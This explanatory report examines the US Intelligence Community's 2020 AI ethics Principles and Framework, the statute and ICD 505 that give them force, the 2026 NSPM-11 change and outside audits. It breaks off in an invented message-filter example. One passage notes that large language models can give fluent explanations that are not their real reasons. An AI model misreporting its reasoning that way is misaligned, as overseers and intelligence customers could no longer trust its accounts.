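# The Six Principles of AI Ethics for the US Intelligence Community

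## What the Principles are and what force they have

The Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community (the Principles) are a one-page statement of how US intelligence agencies should design, develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Intelligence Community (IC) is the group of US agencies and offices, called "IC elements", that carry out intelligence work. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the elements. Its head, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), has duties under the U.S. Code that include providing intelligence and setting policy for the whole community.

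ODNI released the Principles on 23 July 2020, along with a longer guide for staff, the Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community (the Framework). John Ratcliffe, then DNI and now director of the CIA, had approved the Principles a month earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* (2020). The six principles are:

- Respect the Law and Act with Integrity
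- Transparent and Accountable
- Objective and Equitable
- Human-Centered Development and Use
- Secure and Resilient
- Informed by Science and Technology

Each principle has a name followed by one or two sentences, most of which are promises that begin "We will". They are general because they had to suit 17 agencies with different authorities and missions, as Ben Huebner, who then headed ODNI's civil liberties office, told reporters. He contrasted them with the AI principles that the Defense Department had approved that February, which covered only one department. Federal News Network reported that he planned to start with principles, add practical guidance in the Framework, and then move on to use cases from different agencies.

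### The preamble

The text around the six principles determines their legal standing. The Intelligence Community wrote the Principles to guide personnel on "whether and how to develop and use AI", so someone who follows them may conclude that a task does not call for AI. One of the Framework's opening questions is whether a method without AI could reach the same goal at lower risk.

The Principles also "supplement" an older code, ODNI's *Principles of Professional Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, which the DNI issued in 2014 for all IC personnel. Its seven headings are mission, truth, lawfulness, integrity, stewardship, excellence and diversity. These concern the conduct of intelligence professionals, and the 2020 Principles extend the same idea to the people who build, buy or use AI.

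The Principles "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies". They are "general norms" that IC elements "should follow" when they apply those laws and policies. The Principles therefore do not change what is legal, but guide how agencies use the discretion the law leaves them. Suppose an agency lawfully holds a set of recorded calls and may lawfully use software to sort them. A model whose results an analyst can trace and a model whose results nobody can explain may both be legal. The Principles give the agency a reason to prefer the traceable one but do not require it to, since the verb is "should", where a binding rule would use "shall".

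### The Framework

The Framework runs to six pages and consists mostly of questions. The Intelligence Community (2020) wrote it for anyone who procures, designs, builds, uses, protects, consumes or manages AI, and intended technologists, mission staff, risk managers, privacy officers and lawyers to work through it together. It has ten topics:

- the purpose of the system and its risks
- legal obligations on the AI and its data
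- human judgment and accountability
- undesired bias
- testing
- versions and changes
- documentation
- explainability
- periodic review
- stewardship, meaning who maintains the system and eventually retires it

The topics follow the stages of a project and do not match the six principles one for one. For instance, the questions about security appear under testing.

The guide's stated aim is a "reasoned approach to judgment" and a written record of what a team considered. It describes itself as "not a checklist" and says some of its concepts may not apply in every case. It gives no score and requires no sign-off. A few sentences are firmer, though they are still part of a document that presents itself as a guide. For example, teams must test every system for accuracy before deployment, and it must be clear by then who will look after the system.

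The Framework is also "a living document", and Huebner said in 2020 that the IC expected to release updates as the technology evolved. The published text is still labelled "Version 1.0, June 2020", which predates the release of ChatGPT by more than two years. Newer material has gone into separate documents. By July 2026, the IC's index page listed, alongside the Principles and the Framework, interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents.

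### The objection that norms bind nobody

A sceptic can fairly object that the Principles and the Framework bind nobody, because they list no forbidden uses, set no penalty for ignoring them, and give no office the power to halt a project. The closest they come is the Framework's last question, which is whether the person who receives a complaint about a system has authority to modify, limit or stop it, but the Framework does not require the answer to be "yes".

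When the documents came out, Dean Souleles, who led ODNI's Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines hub, gave the official reply that it was "too early to define a long list of do's and don'ts". Staff first had to understand how the technology worked and spend time under the new guidelines, he said in remarks published by Federal News Network. Breaking Defense reported that he also compared the technology to a fast-moving train and said working groups were already preparing standards and procedures for practitioners.

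This is a good answer for technical thresholds, since any accuracy figure that ODNI had fixed in 2020 would have been useless within a few years. It is weaker for prohibitions, because officials can rule out a use of AI without knowing how the next model will work. The Biden administration set restrictions on use in October 2024, and ODNI adopted them three months later. The argument that it is too early to set rules also gets weaker every year. Congress and later DNIs did set rules, but in other documents. Two of those documents refer back to the Principles, and whatever binding force the 2020 text now has comes from those references.

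### The duty on the DNI

The earliest reference is in section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, which became law on 23 December 2022. Section 6702 is now section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (a)(1) requires the DNI to establish and periodically review policies for how the IC acquires, develops and uses AI. Under subsection (a)(2), the DNI must ensure that those policies are consistent with the principles in ODNI's 2020 guidance "or any successor guidance".

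A DNI who issued an IC-wide AI policy that contradicted the Principles, while leaving the Principles in place, would break the law. The Principles therefore have more force than they did in 2020, when no statute backed them. Only Congress, not the president, can repeal the requirement that such policies be consistent with them.

The duty is still narrow, because it falls on the DNI and concerns only policies. An analyst or agency head who ignores the Principles does not breach section 3334m. The policies need only be "consistent with" the Principles, and a policy that never mentions bias is arguably consistent with a principle about bias. The section contains no penalty and no right to sue. Its declared purpose is "to accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI, so the ethics requirement is a condition on an instruction to adopt AI faster.

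The most important phrase, "any successor guidance", keeps the duty in force if ODNI updates its text, which is presumably why Congress included it. It also lets the DNI write both the standard and what must be consistent with it. ODNI could replace the six principles with three weaker ones, and the law would then require consistency only with those. Congress set no minimum content for a successor and did not require ODNI to publish one.

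The statute's drafting is also slightly unclear. It combines the titles of the Principles and the Framework, as if they were one document, and requires consistency with "the principles outlined" in it. The Framework's many questions are hard to describe as principles, but its introduction has ten statements of what AI "should" do or be, and a lawyer could argue that the duty of consistency covers those.

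Congress has amended the section twice and kept the reference to the Principles both times. In December 2023 it gave the DNI a year to produce a specified set of policies, including a shared vocabulary and minimum guidelines for evaluating models, and ordered an annual review of each. In December 2025 it added chief AI officers for the elements and testing standards proportionate to risk, and told the DNI to revise existing policies as the DNI considers necessary. The official copy of the Code predates the 2025 changes, but a more recent unofficial copy, PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, has the same wording in subsection (a)(2), which contains the reference.

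### The duty on the agencies

DNI Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505 on 17 January 2025, after the 22 December 2024 deadline that Congress had set in 2023 and three days before the change of administration. An ICD is a binding policy that the DNI issues to all IC elements. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists section 6702 among its legal authorities. Much of the directive sets up a chief AI officer for the IC and one for each element, a registry of models, and periodic audits. It also requires further guidance on AI that takes in or may produce information about a US person. The term broadly means a US citizen, permanent resident or US organisation, and intelligence agencies must handle information about them under special limits.

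Section D.3.d requires each element to develop and apply safeguards to protect civil liberties and privacy, in consultation with its own senior civil liberties and privacy official. "At a minimum", the safeguards "shall include adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics", such as the Framework and the Principles "or successor documents". The 2020 "should" is now "shall", and the duty now falls on every element as well as on the DNI.

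Apart from its provisions on risk management, ICD 505 does not apply to free public tools that staff use unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everybody else. It also does not apply to trials of a product before purchase, or to AI that a parent department supplies for non-intelligence purposes and keeps off IC networks. D.3.d therefore does not cover an analyst who uses a free chatbot on ordinary public terms, although the Principles contain no such exception. Since December 2025 the statute has required the DNI's policies to cover, as far as possible, public models that run in classified environments. ICD 505 probably applies to those models already, since a model on a classified network is unlikely to be available on public terms.

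It is less clear whether the clause makes all of the Principles compulsory, but its wording suggests that it does. The phrase "adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics" does not limit which parts apply. However, adherence is one of a set of safeguards for civil liberties and privacy, a purpose that suits a principle about respecting the law better than one about keeping up with scientific research. An element could therefore argue that it has to follow the Principles only so far as they protect rights.

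It is harder to say what "adherence" to such documents means. An element that has worked through the Framework's questions and recorded its answers has plausibly adhered to it, whatever the answers were. D.3.d requires elements to complete this exercise but does not prescribe its outcome.

The directive provides for checks, all of them inside the government. Elements audit their own AI and must have procedures for reporting misuse, anonymously where appropriate. ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer, who checks that IC policy protects privacy and civil liberties, reports to the DNI at least once a year. ICD 505 specifies no penalties. In the Principles' favour, it contains no waiver for D.3.d, although elements may waive the minimum risk management practices elsewhere in the directive.

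### The change of presidential policy

When Haines signed ICD 505, the presidential policy behind it was NSM-25, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The directive relies on NSM-25 in several places. Under section D.3.e, IC elements assess the impact of their AI in line with NSM-25, a companion framework of the same date, and guidance from the Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer. Under D.5.b, the IC's risk management framework must incorporate the use restrictions and minimum practices from NSM-25 and the companion framework.

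On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced that policy with NSPM-11. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the directive calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect the rights it mentions.

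NSPM-11 does not define "associated guidance" or mention the Principles by name. The phrase plainly covers the companion framework to NSM-25, but almost certainly not the Principles. A DNI of the first Trump administration approved them four years before NSM-25 existed, and a memorandum cannot override the statute that refers to them. Section 7 of NSPM-11 also preserves the powers that the law gives agency heads and requires them to carry out the memorandum consistently with applicable law.

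Whether NSPM-11 also cancelled ICD 505 is less clear. One of the directive's stated purposes is to advance the goals of NSM-25, so it could count as associated guidance. But its listed authorities are the National Security Act, section 6702 and Executive Order 12333, the basic order on intelligence activities, and NSPM-11 leaves all of them in place. Section 3(e) also requires the heads of IC agencies to update their existing policies, which would be odd if section 3(f) had just cancelled the main one. ICD 505 therefore probably remains in force, with gaps. D.3.d is intact, but D.3.e and D.5.b refer to documents that the president has withdrawn. Lawyers could treat the Biden restrictions either as void or as rules that ODNI made its own by adopting them.

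ICD 505 already contains an outdated reference. ODNI made technical amendments to the directive after Trump's executive orders of 20 January 2025 on diversity programmes and related matters, but the amended text still mentions chief AI officers under Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked the same day.

The larger but slower risk to the Principles comes from section 3(e) of NSPM-11, which requires agency heads to bring "all relevant policies and guidance" into line with the memorandum and review them every year. The Principles are guidance. The memorandum's policy section does not contradict them outright, and it requires respect for civil liberties and bars unlawful surveillance. But it also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants to move quickly might well consider six pages of questions such a barrier. If ODNI did rewrite the Principles,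 the successor clauses in the statute and in ICD 505 would apply to the new text, whatever it contained.

### The position in late 2026

Agency heads must make those updates only after other officials have issued the guidance that section 3 of NSPM-11 calls for. For the IC, the main guidance is a governance policy for AI in national security systems, the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military and classified work. The Director of the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems are responsible for issuing it. Trump re-established the committee in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), and the IC's chief information officer acts for the DNI on it. The policy was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether it has been issued. A classified annex was due on the same day, so part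 of the answer may not be public.

The status of ICD 505 is only slightly clearer. ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes it. In July 2026, a month after NSPM-11, a similar list from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dated the directive 17 January 2025 and showed no later version. It is not known whether ODNI has revised it since then. Until ODNI does, elements can still apply the directive's ethics clause, but its risk management provisions depend on a withdrawn policy.

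In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools. Section 3334m appears to cover such a policy, in which case the DNI would have to ensure that it is consistent with the Principles.

### The new name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in official use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order is titled "President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence". Agencies have adopted the term unevenly. In October DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the department had extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official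 titles. In December Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI".

The IC has followed the order, at least on its website. In July its index page listed the "Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community". By November the page listed the "Principles of Super Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community", and the Framework, the interim guidance on foundation models and the companion framework to NSM-25 also had new titles. The companion framework was still listed five months after Trump rescinded it, so a document's presence on the page appears to be weak evidence that it has legal force. An older ODNI page, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, keeps the original name under an archive notice.

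Only the titles are known to have changed. The order did not require a new text. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the new term applies to future documents, and that earlier ones stay as they are unless an agency or Congress modifies them. The IC may have only relabelled its links, in which case the 2020 Principles stand as Ratcliffe approved them. If ODNI reissued the document, the new version is "successor guidance" under the statute and a "successor document" under ICD 505, and both duties carry over to it. The range of technology covered is the same in either case, because the order's definition of SI includes the existing statutory definition of AI, which ICD 505 and NSPM-11 also use.

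## Lawfulness and integrity, transparency and accountability

The first principle, "Respect the Law and Act with Integrity", commits the IC to using AI "in a manner that respects human dignity, rights, and freedoms". The IC will also "fully comply with applicable legal authorities" and follow the policies and procedures that protect privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties.

The promise to comply with the law adds little, since agencies must do so anyway. The mention of policies and procedures is useful because internal rules provide much of the restraint on an intelligence agency. The promise to respect human dignity is broader than any one statute. The word "human" includes everyone, even the foreigners abroad who are the IC's main subjects and have few rights under US law. Anyone who takes this promise seriously has to ask whether a lawful use of AI is also decent.

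A dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic shows why the difference matters. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its use for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He would give the job to Congress. Until the question is settled, the promise to comply with the law is only as strict as the agency's own reading of the law. The promise about dignity could cover legal but objectionable uses, but no official is responsible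 for applying it.

### The law behind the principle

The Constitution comes first. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment protects speech, religion and association. Neither amendment gives much protection to foreigners overseas.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, assigns the agencies their roles. It lets them collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, known as the "Attorney General guidelines". Each element has its own guidelines, which regulate collection, retention and dissemination, but it is not obvious which of these an agency is doing when it trains a model. ICD 505 acknowledges a gap of this kind by calling for further guidance on AI and data about US persons. The Attorney General guidelines prevail over that guidance if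 the two conflict.

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records about citizens and permanent residents that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier. Agencies must publish a notice describing each set of these records, although they can exempt many intelligence and investigative files from parts of the Act. The Intelligence Community's Framework summarises the Act as a rule that agencies should use data in ways compatible with the purpose for which they collected it. This is somewhat stricter than the statute, which applies the compatibility test to certain disclosures outside the agency and allows the agency's own staff to see a record if they need it for their duties.

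Foreigners gained some protection from an order President Biden signed two years after the Principles appeared. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), numbered 14086, recognises that all persons "should be treated with dignity and respect, regardless of their nationality", and sets safeguards on that basis. This is the closest the law comes to the first principle's language about dignity, but the order covers only signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. It applies to a model that sorts intercepted messages but not to one that sorts location data bought from a broker.

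The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, has reviewed how the IC carries out the order. In September, PCLOB (2025) found that the elements had aligned their rules for foreigners' personal information from signals intelligence with their rules for US persons. It knew of no significant breach. The order also lets people in approved countries complain to ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer, whose decisions can be challenged in a Data Protection Review Court. In November, PCLOB (2025) reported that the scheme had received one qualifying complaint since July 2023. The low number proves little, since people rarely learn that an agency has intercepted their messages.

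The order appears to remain in force. Its safeguards underpin the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data from Europe to the United States (Fortune, 2025). The framework was still operating in November 2026 (Duball, 2026), but a challenge to it, partly about the review court's independence, was pending before the EU's highest court. A president could also revoke the order at any time.

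### An invented example: clearance files as training data

The Framework's questions apply to the following hypothetical case. An agency's security office wants a model to flag employees who may be about to leak secrets. It proposes to train the model on files the agency gathered when deciding who should get a security clearance.

The team must first ask which authorities, agreements or contracts govern each source of data, and who can explain their limits. A clearance file, for example, may hold the applicant's own answers, notes of interviews with neighbours, police records and a credit report. The contract for the credit report may allow its use only in clearance decisions. If another agency carried out the investigation, an agreement with that agency may also apply.

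The team then asks what restrictions, including those in the Privacy Act, apply to using the data. The agency can argue that the purposes are compatible, because clearances also exist to keep secrets away from people who would betray them. But applicants supplied the information for a decision about themselves, and the agency would use it in the model to judge their colleagues for years afterwards. The agency's argument is fairly good for an employee's own answers but much weaker for details about relatives and former spouses, who never applied for a clearance.

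Storage and retention raise a harder problem because the agency may have to destroy a file after a set period, but deleting the file does not remove what a model has learned from it. ICD 505 requires elements to determine whether a model could reveal or recreate classified data. It has no matching test for unclassified personal data, which makes up much of a clearance file.

The Framework also includes a question about later uses of the AI for which the law prohibits using the underlying data. For instance, the personnel office might want to use the same model to help choose whom to promote. The last question is whether combining data creates new legal risks. If the team links the files to door-badge records and computer logs and stores a risk score under each employee's name, the agency may well need to publish a new Privacy Act notice.

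The Framework leaves the answers to the team, but ICD 505's rule on training data is binding. Under section D.3.b of ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), elements may train AI only on synthetic data or on data "obtained or derived from, and used, in accordance with applicable law and policy". The words "and used" mean that training on the clearance files must itself be a lawful use, even if the agency collected them lawfully.

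The rule seems to permit synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, without conditions. Yet synthetic clearance files made from real ones are arguably "derived from" them, which raises the same legal question. The rule also covers only training by an element or on its behalf. It would not apply if an agency bought an insider-threat model that a vendor had already trained on its own data, although the directive calls for separate guidance on models whose training data may include information about US persons.

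The promise about dignity still applies if the lawyers approve the project. Some of these employees had to disclose a debt or a course of therapy to get a job. The team could respect their dignity by leaving out medical details and everything about relatives, even where the law would let it keep them.

### What "appropriate transparency" allows

Under the second principle, "Transparent and Accountable", the Intelligence Community promises "appropriate transparency to the public and our customers" about its AI methods, applications and uses, "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability by ...". "Customers" are the people who receive intelligence, such as policymakers and military commanders.

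Each qualifier gives an agency a different reason to withhold something, and an official who wanted to disclose nothing could probably find one that applied. "Appropriate" lets an agency tell different audiences different things. "Security" covers secrets such as how it collects information. "Technology" presumably covers models that nobody can fully explain. "Releasability" applies to unclassified material that an agency is still not allowed to publish, such as personal data, a contractor's trade secrets or information from an allied service.

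But the rest of the sentence favors disclosure, because it requires consistency with the U.S. Intelligence Community's 2015 Principles of Intelligence Transparency. Under those principles, agencies should explain their mission, the laws that govern them and the system that checks compliance. They should release information proactively and, in appropriate circumstances, explain why they cannot release something. They should never classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. An agency that kept an AI failure secret to avoid embarrassment would therefore breach the second AI ethics principle.

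The transparency code is a set of "general norms" and does not override law, but the Federation of American Scientists thought the code's implementation plan could provide "new grounds to challenge unnecessary secrecy". The code's ban on classifying information to hide wrongdoing is firmer than its other provisions because it also appears in the binding executive order on classification.

The second principle does not mention overseers, the third group with an interest in how AI works, which includes the congressional intelligence committees, inspectors general and courts. The Framework, however, calls for methods that let "users, overseers, and the public, as appropriate" understand how and why an AI produced its output. Overseers with clearances can see much that the public cannot, so limits on public release are a poor reason to withhold information from them.

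### "How do you know this?"

Under the Framework, staff should consider how they would answer a customer who read an AI-assisted report and asked, "How do you know this?" They should be able to describe the data and tools behind the output, how they measured its accuracy, and how someone independently verified the result.

The test matters because, in the Framework's words, AI can succeed "despite using inappropriate criteria". For example, a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images might score well in trials only because every training picture of a launcher was taken in winter and the model learned to detect snow. Telling the customer that the model is 95% accurate would be true, but useless for judging an image taken in July. It would be better to tell the customer which images the model learned from, how it performed on summer images, and what other source confirmed the launcher.

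None of this requires a full account of the model's inner workings, which nobody can give for the large language models that now do much of this work. Such a model will produce fluent reasons for its answer if asked, but they may not be the real ones, so checks from outside the model are more useful to the customer. ICD 505 supports these checks by requiring staff to keep data traceable from an AI's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

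The directive also requires recipients to be told when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps, was already doing this in 2025. Freedberg (2025) reported that it labels such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label identifies products that no person has worked on, without indicating how far a commander should trust them.

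### Who answers for an AI system

In the second half of the principle, the Intelligence Community promises mechanisms to "identify responsibilities and provide accountability" for AI and its outcomes. For this, the Framework relies on the accountable human, a named person who answers for a system. Its questions cover who that person should be, what qualifications the role needs, how accountability passes to a successor, and whether accountable humans know that they have been chosen. The last question is sensible in an organisation where staff rotate between posts.

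ICD 505 does not use the term "accountable human" or require one named person for each system. It holds IC personnel "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions based on AI, and has each element's chief AI officer oversee its systems until they are removed from use. That officer seems best placed to stop a faulty system, but the directive does not expressly grant that power. The arrangement could also leave an analyst blamed for a flaw that only the developers could have seen. The Framework guards against this better, because one of its questions is what the accountable human needs to know to judge whether the AI is reliable.

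The directive is stronger on procedure:

| Mechanism | What ICD 505 requires | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse reports | Elements set up reporting procedures and tell users how to raise concerns | The element's chief AI officer and oversight offices, and the IC's chief AI officer where appropriate |
| Audits | Elements periodically audit their own AI for performance and compliance | Staff of the same element |
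| Model registry | Elements register every AI model | IC staff, with separate registries possible for closely held models |
| Marking | Elements tell recipients about AI-derived data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it | Recipients of the data |
| Waivers | Elements may waive minimum risk practices and normally report each waiver within three days | The IC's chief AI officer, who makes it available to the Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer |

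These mechanisms could catch many problems. A registry makes it harder to forget that a model exists, and a three-day deadline discourages quiet exceptions. But elements audit themselves at intervals they choose and can grant waivers without outside approval. The withdrawal of NSM-25 has also made it unclear which minimum practices still apply.

### Accountability under NSPM-11

Section 2(d) of President Trump's June 2026 memorandum forbids the use of AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and under it "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations. This places responsibility at the top of an agency, whereas the Framework calls for an accountable person close to each system. The two are compatible, and an agency head who expects to answer for a failure has a reason to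 appoint accountable people below.

EPIC dismissed the memorandum's references to rights as "lip service". It pointed out that NSPM-11 has nothing similar to the framework issued with NSM-25, which prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices. It also objected to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, because US privacy protections extend to noncitizens who are US persons.

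EPIC is right about the law, which the memorandum cannot change. The danger is that agencies will copy the narrower phrase into their own policies when they update them. That phrase also differs greatly from the "human dignity" of the first principle. The complaint about missing detail was strong in June, but it is harder to judge now because the memorandum's classified annex may contain rules that EPIC cannot see.

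Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official and Nguyen's co-author, views the text more favorably. He sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and thinks the accountability language would be a meaningful step if officials took it seriously. He doubts that people will trust this White House to do so, because accountability rules work only if those who enforce them respect institutional checks.

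### Whether outsiders can check

Almost everything in the table above stays inside the government. Citizens cannot read the registry, count the waivers or learn what an audit found, so they cannot tell whether an agency follows the Principles or merely cites them.

ODNI holds that agencies can discuss classified work in general terms, describing their mission, rules and oversight without exposing an operation, and the transparency code reflects this position. This reasonably answers the charge of total secrecy, and the publication of the Framework and ICD 505 supports it. But a general description can show only that rules exist. Someone with access has to check whether staff follow them and then tell the public.

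Publication can also come late. In November 2026 EPIC sued ODNI to obtain the release of a court ruling on Section 702, the law under which agencies compel US companies to help them collect foreigners' communications. The ruling was 72 days overdue while Congress was considering whether to renew the law (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The case is not about AI, but ODNI would also decide much of what the public learns about AI.

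The best evidence so far comes from inspectors general, whom Congress required to audit AI work in the 2023 intelligence act. DOJ OIG (2024), an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, examined two IC elements, the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Both were in the early stages of adopting AI, and the DEA office had only one AI tool, borrowed from another element. The FBI had published an AI policy, begun an inventory and set up an AI Ethics Council. The auditors called these "important initial steps" towards consistency with ODNI guidance, as FedScoop reported.

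The FBI council matters most here because it reviews real projects under a framework aligned with ODNI's guidelines. It was also slow, with pending reviews averaging 170 days in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns*. The wait suggests that the review was more than a formality, but also that the council lacked the capacity for its workload.

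Other audits dealt more with administration than ethics. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) examined whether the Energy Department had met the act's requirements for bringing AI into its intelligence work. Treasury OIG (2025) found that the DNI had consulted Treasury's intelligence office on only two of the 16 provisions that required coordination or consultation with the elements. The office may therefore not know the rules well.

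Public inventories of AI uses would help outsiders, but they miss most intelligence work. The FBI, which is also a law enforcement agency, had 50 entries in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, more than double its previous number, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA and NGA, is exempt from the inventory requirement, as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, noted in a report on generative AI. Requiring agencies to publish also doesn't guarantee good information. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) found that the Department of Homeland Security, most of which is outside the IC, and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

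The most recent outside check is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), which reviewed how the Defense Department carries out "Responsible AI", its programme for applying its own AI principles. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of GAO's findings, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete as of April 2026. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing gap.

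GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. Respondents in four cases said that no requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and respondents in three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, which is a serious gap for any intelligence agency that depends on such systems.

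This is only a partial check on the IC. The survey included two intelligence agencies, NGA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not the NSA, and the CIA and FBI are outside the Defense Department. GAO measured the department against the department's own principles rather than the IC's, and said that GAO's 10 cases do not represent the rest. Still, the department adopted its principles five months before ODNI published the IC's, and wrote a far more detailed plan for applying them. If the department has struggled to staff the work, there is little reason to assume that the IC has done better in secret.

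Congress may give overseers more access. In July 2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would give the IC's inspector general new authorities and write the post of IC chief AI officer into law, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

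## Objectivity and equity, and human judgment

The third principle, "Objective and Equitable", is a single sentence. In it, the Intelligence Community promises to "take affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias", and bases this on "our commitment to providing objective intelligence". Read alone, the sentence treats bias as a problem because it makes intelligence wrong. Equity appears only in the title, which leaves open whether the principle also protects people from unfair treatment.

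### The analytic standards behind "objective intelligence"

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and independent of political considerations. ODNI turned this requirement into a set of standards in 2007, and the DNI approved revised versions in 2015 and 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *IC Analytic Standards*. The standards are in ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

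Under ICD 203, analysis must be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine rules of tradecraft, such as explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternative explanations. The objectivity standard requires analysts to be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning" and to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias". The Framework misquotes "reasoning" as "risks", and the error is still on the IC's website.

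ICD 203 mainly addresses human bias, such as when an analyst clings to an old judgment or shades an assessment to suit a policymaker. Colleagues who notice can complain within their own element and then to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, a senior official who works independently and can open an inquiry. These remedies suit software less well, because a model's skew usually comes from its data and its designers' choices, and a filter that selects the messages an analyst sees is not itself an "analytic product" under ICD 203. ICD 505 narrows this gap by requiring elements, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that staff can meet the analytic standards.

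Under ICD 203, analysts should also name or identify people only for a specific analytic purpose, and must follow their element's procedures for preventing and correcting errors in personal information. These rules help people whom a report describes wrongly, but they do not address whether such errors affect one group more than another.

### Why the Framework targets only "undesired" bias

The Intelligence Community acknowledges in the Framework that it deliberately builds some "biases" into its AI to screen out irrelevant information, focus on specific foreign targets, and limit the collection and use of information about US persons. A system that gave equal attention to every message in the world would be useless, and much of what it did would be illegal in the United States.

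The Framework defines undesired bias as bias that could "undermine analytic validity and reliability, harm individuals, or impact civil liberties". Because the definition uses "or", bias that harms individuals is undesired even if the resulting intelligence is just as accurate, and "individuals" includes foreigners. One of the Framework's questions is how the AI avoids "perpetuating historical biases and discrimination". The Framework therefore covers fairness, and it is the best evidence that "Equitable" in the principle's title means something.

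The Framework's protection against bias is weak. Teams should reduce undesired bias in an AI system as far as they can "without undermining its efficacy and utility", so performance takes priority if the two conflict. Each team decides how much bias to accept. The Framework does not include a measure of fairness or require anyone to compare error rates between groups.

An agency could also defend a crude shortcut as a deliberate focus on foreign targets. For example, a model might treat everyone who writes in a certain dialect as suspicious because some targets write in it. The sensible reading is that the agency intends to select its targets, and mistakes about people who merely resemble them are undesired. The Framework supports this reading but does not state it explicitly.

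### An invented example: the message filter

Suppose an agency runs a filter over 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are relevant to its work. The filter catches 90% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
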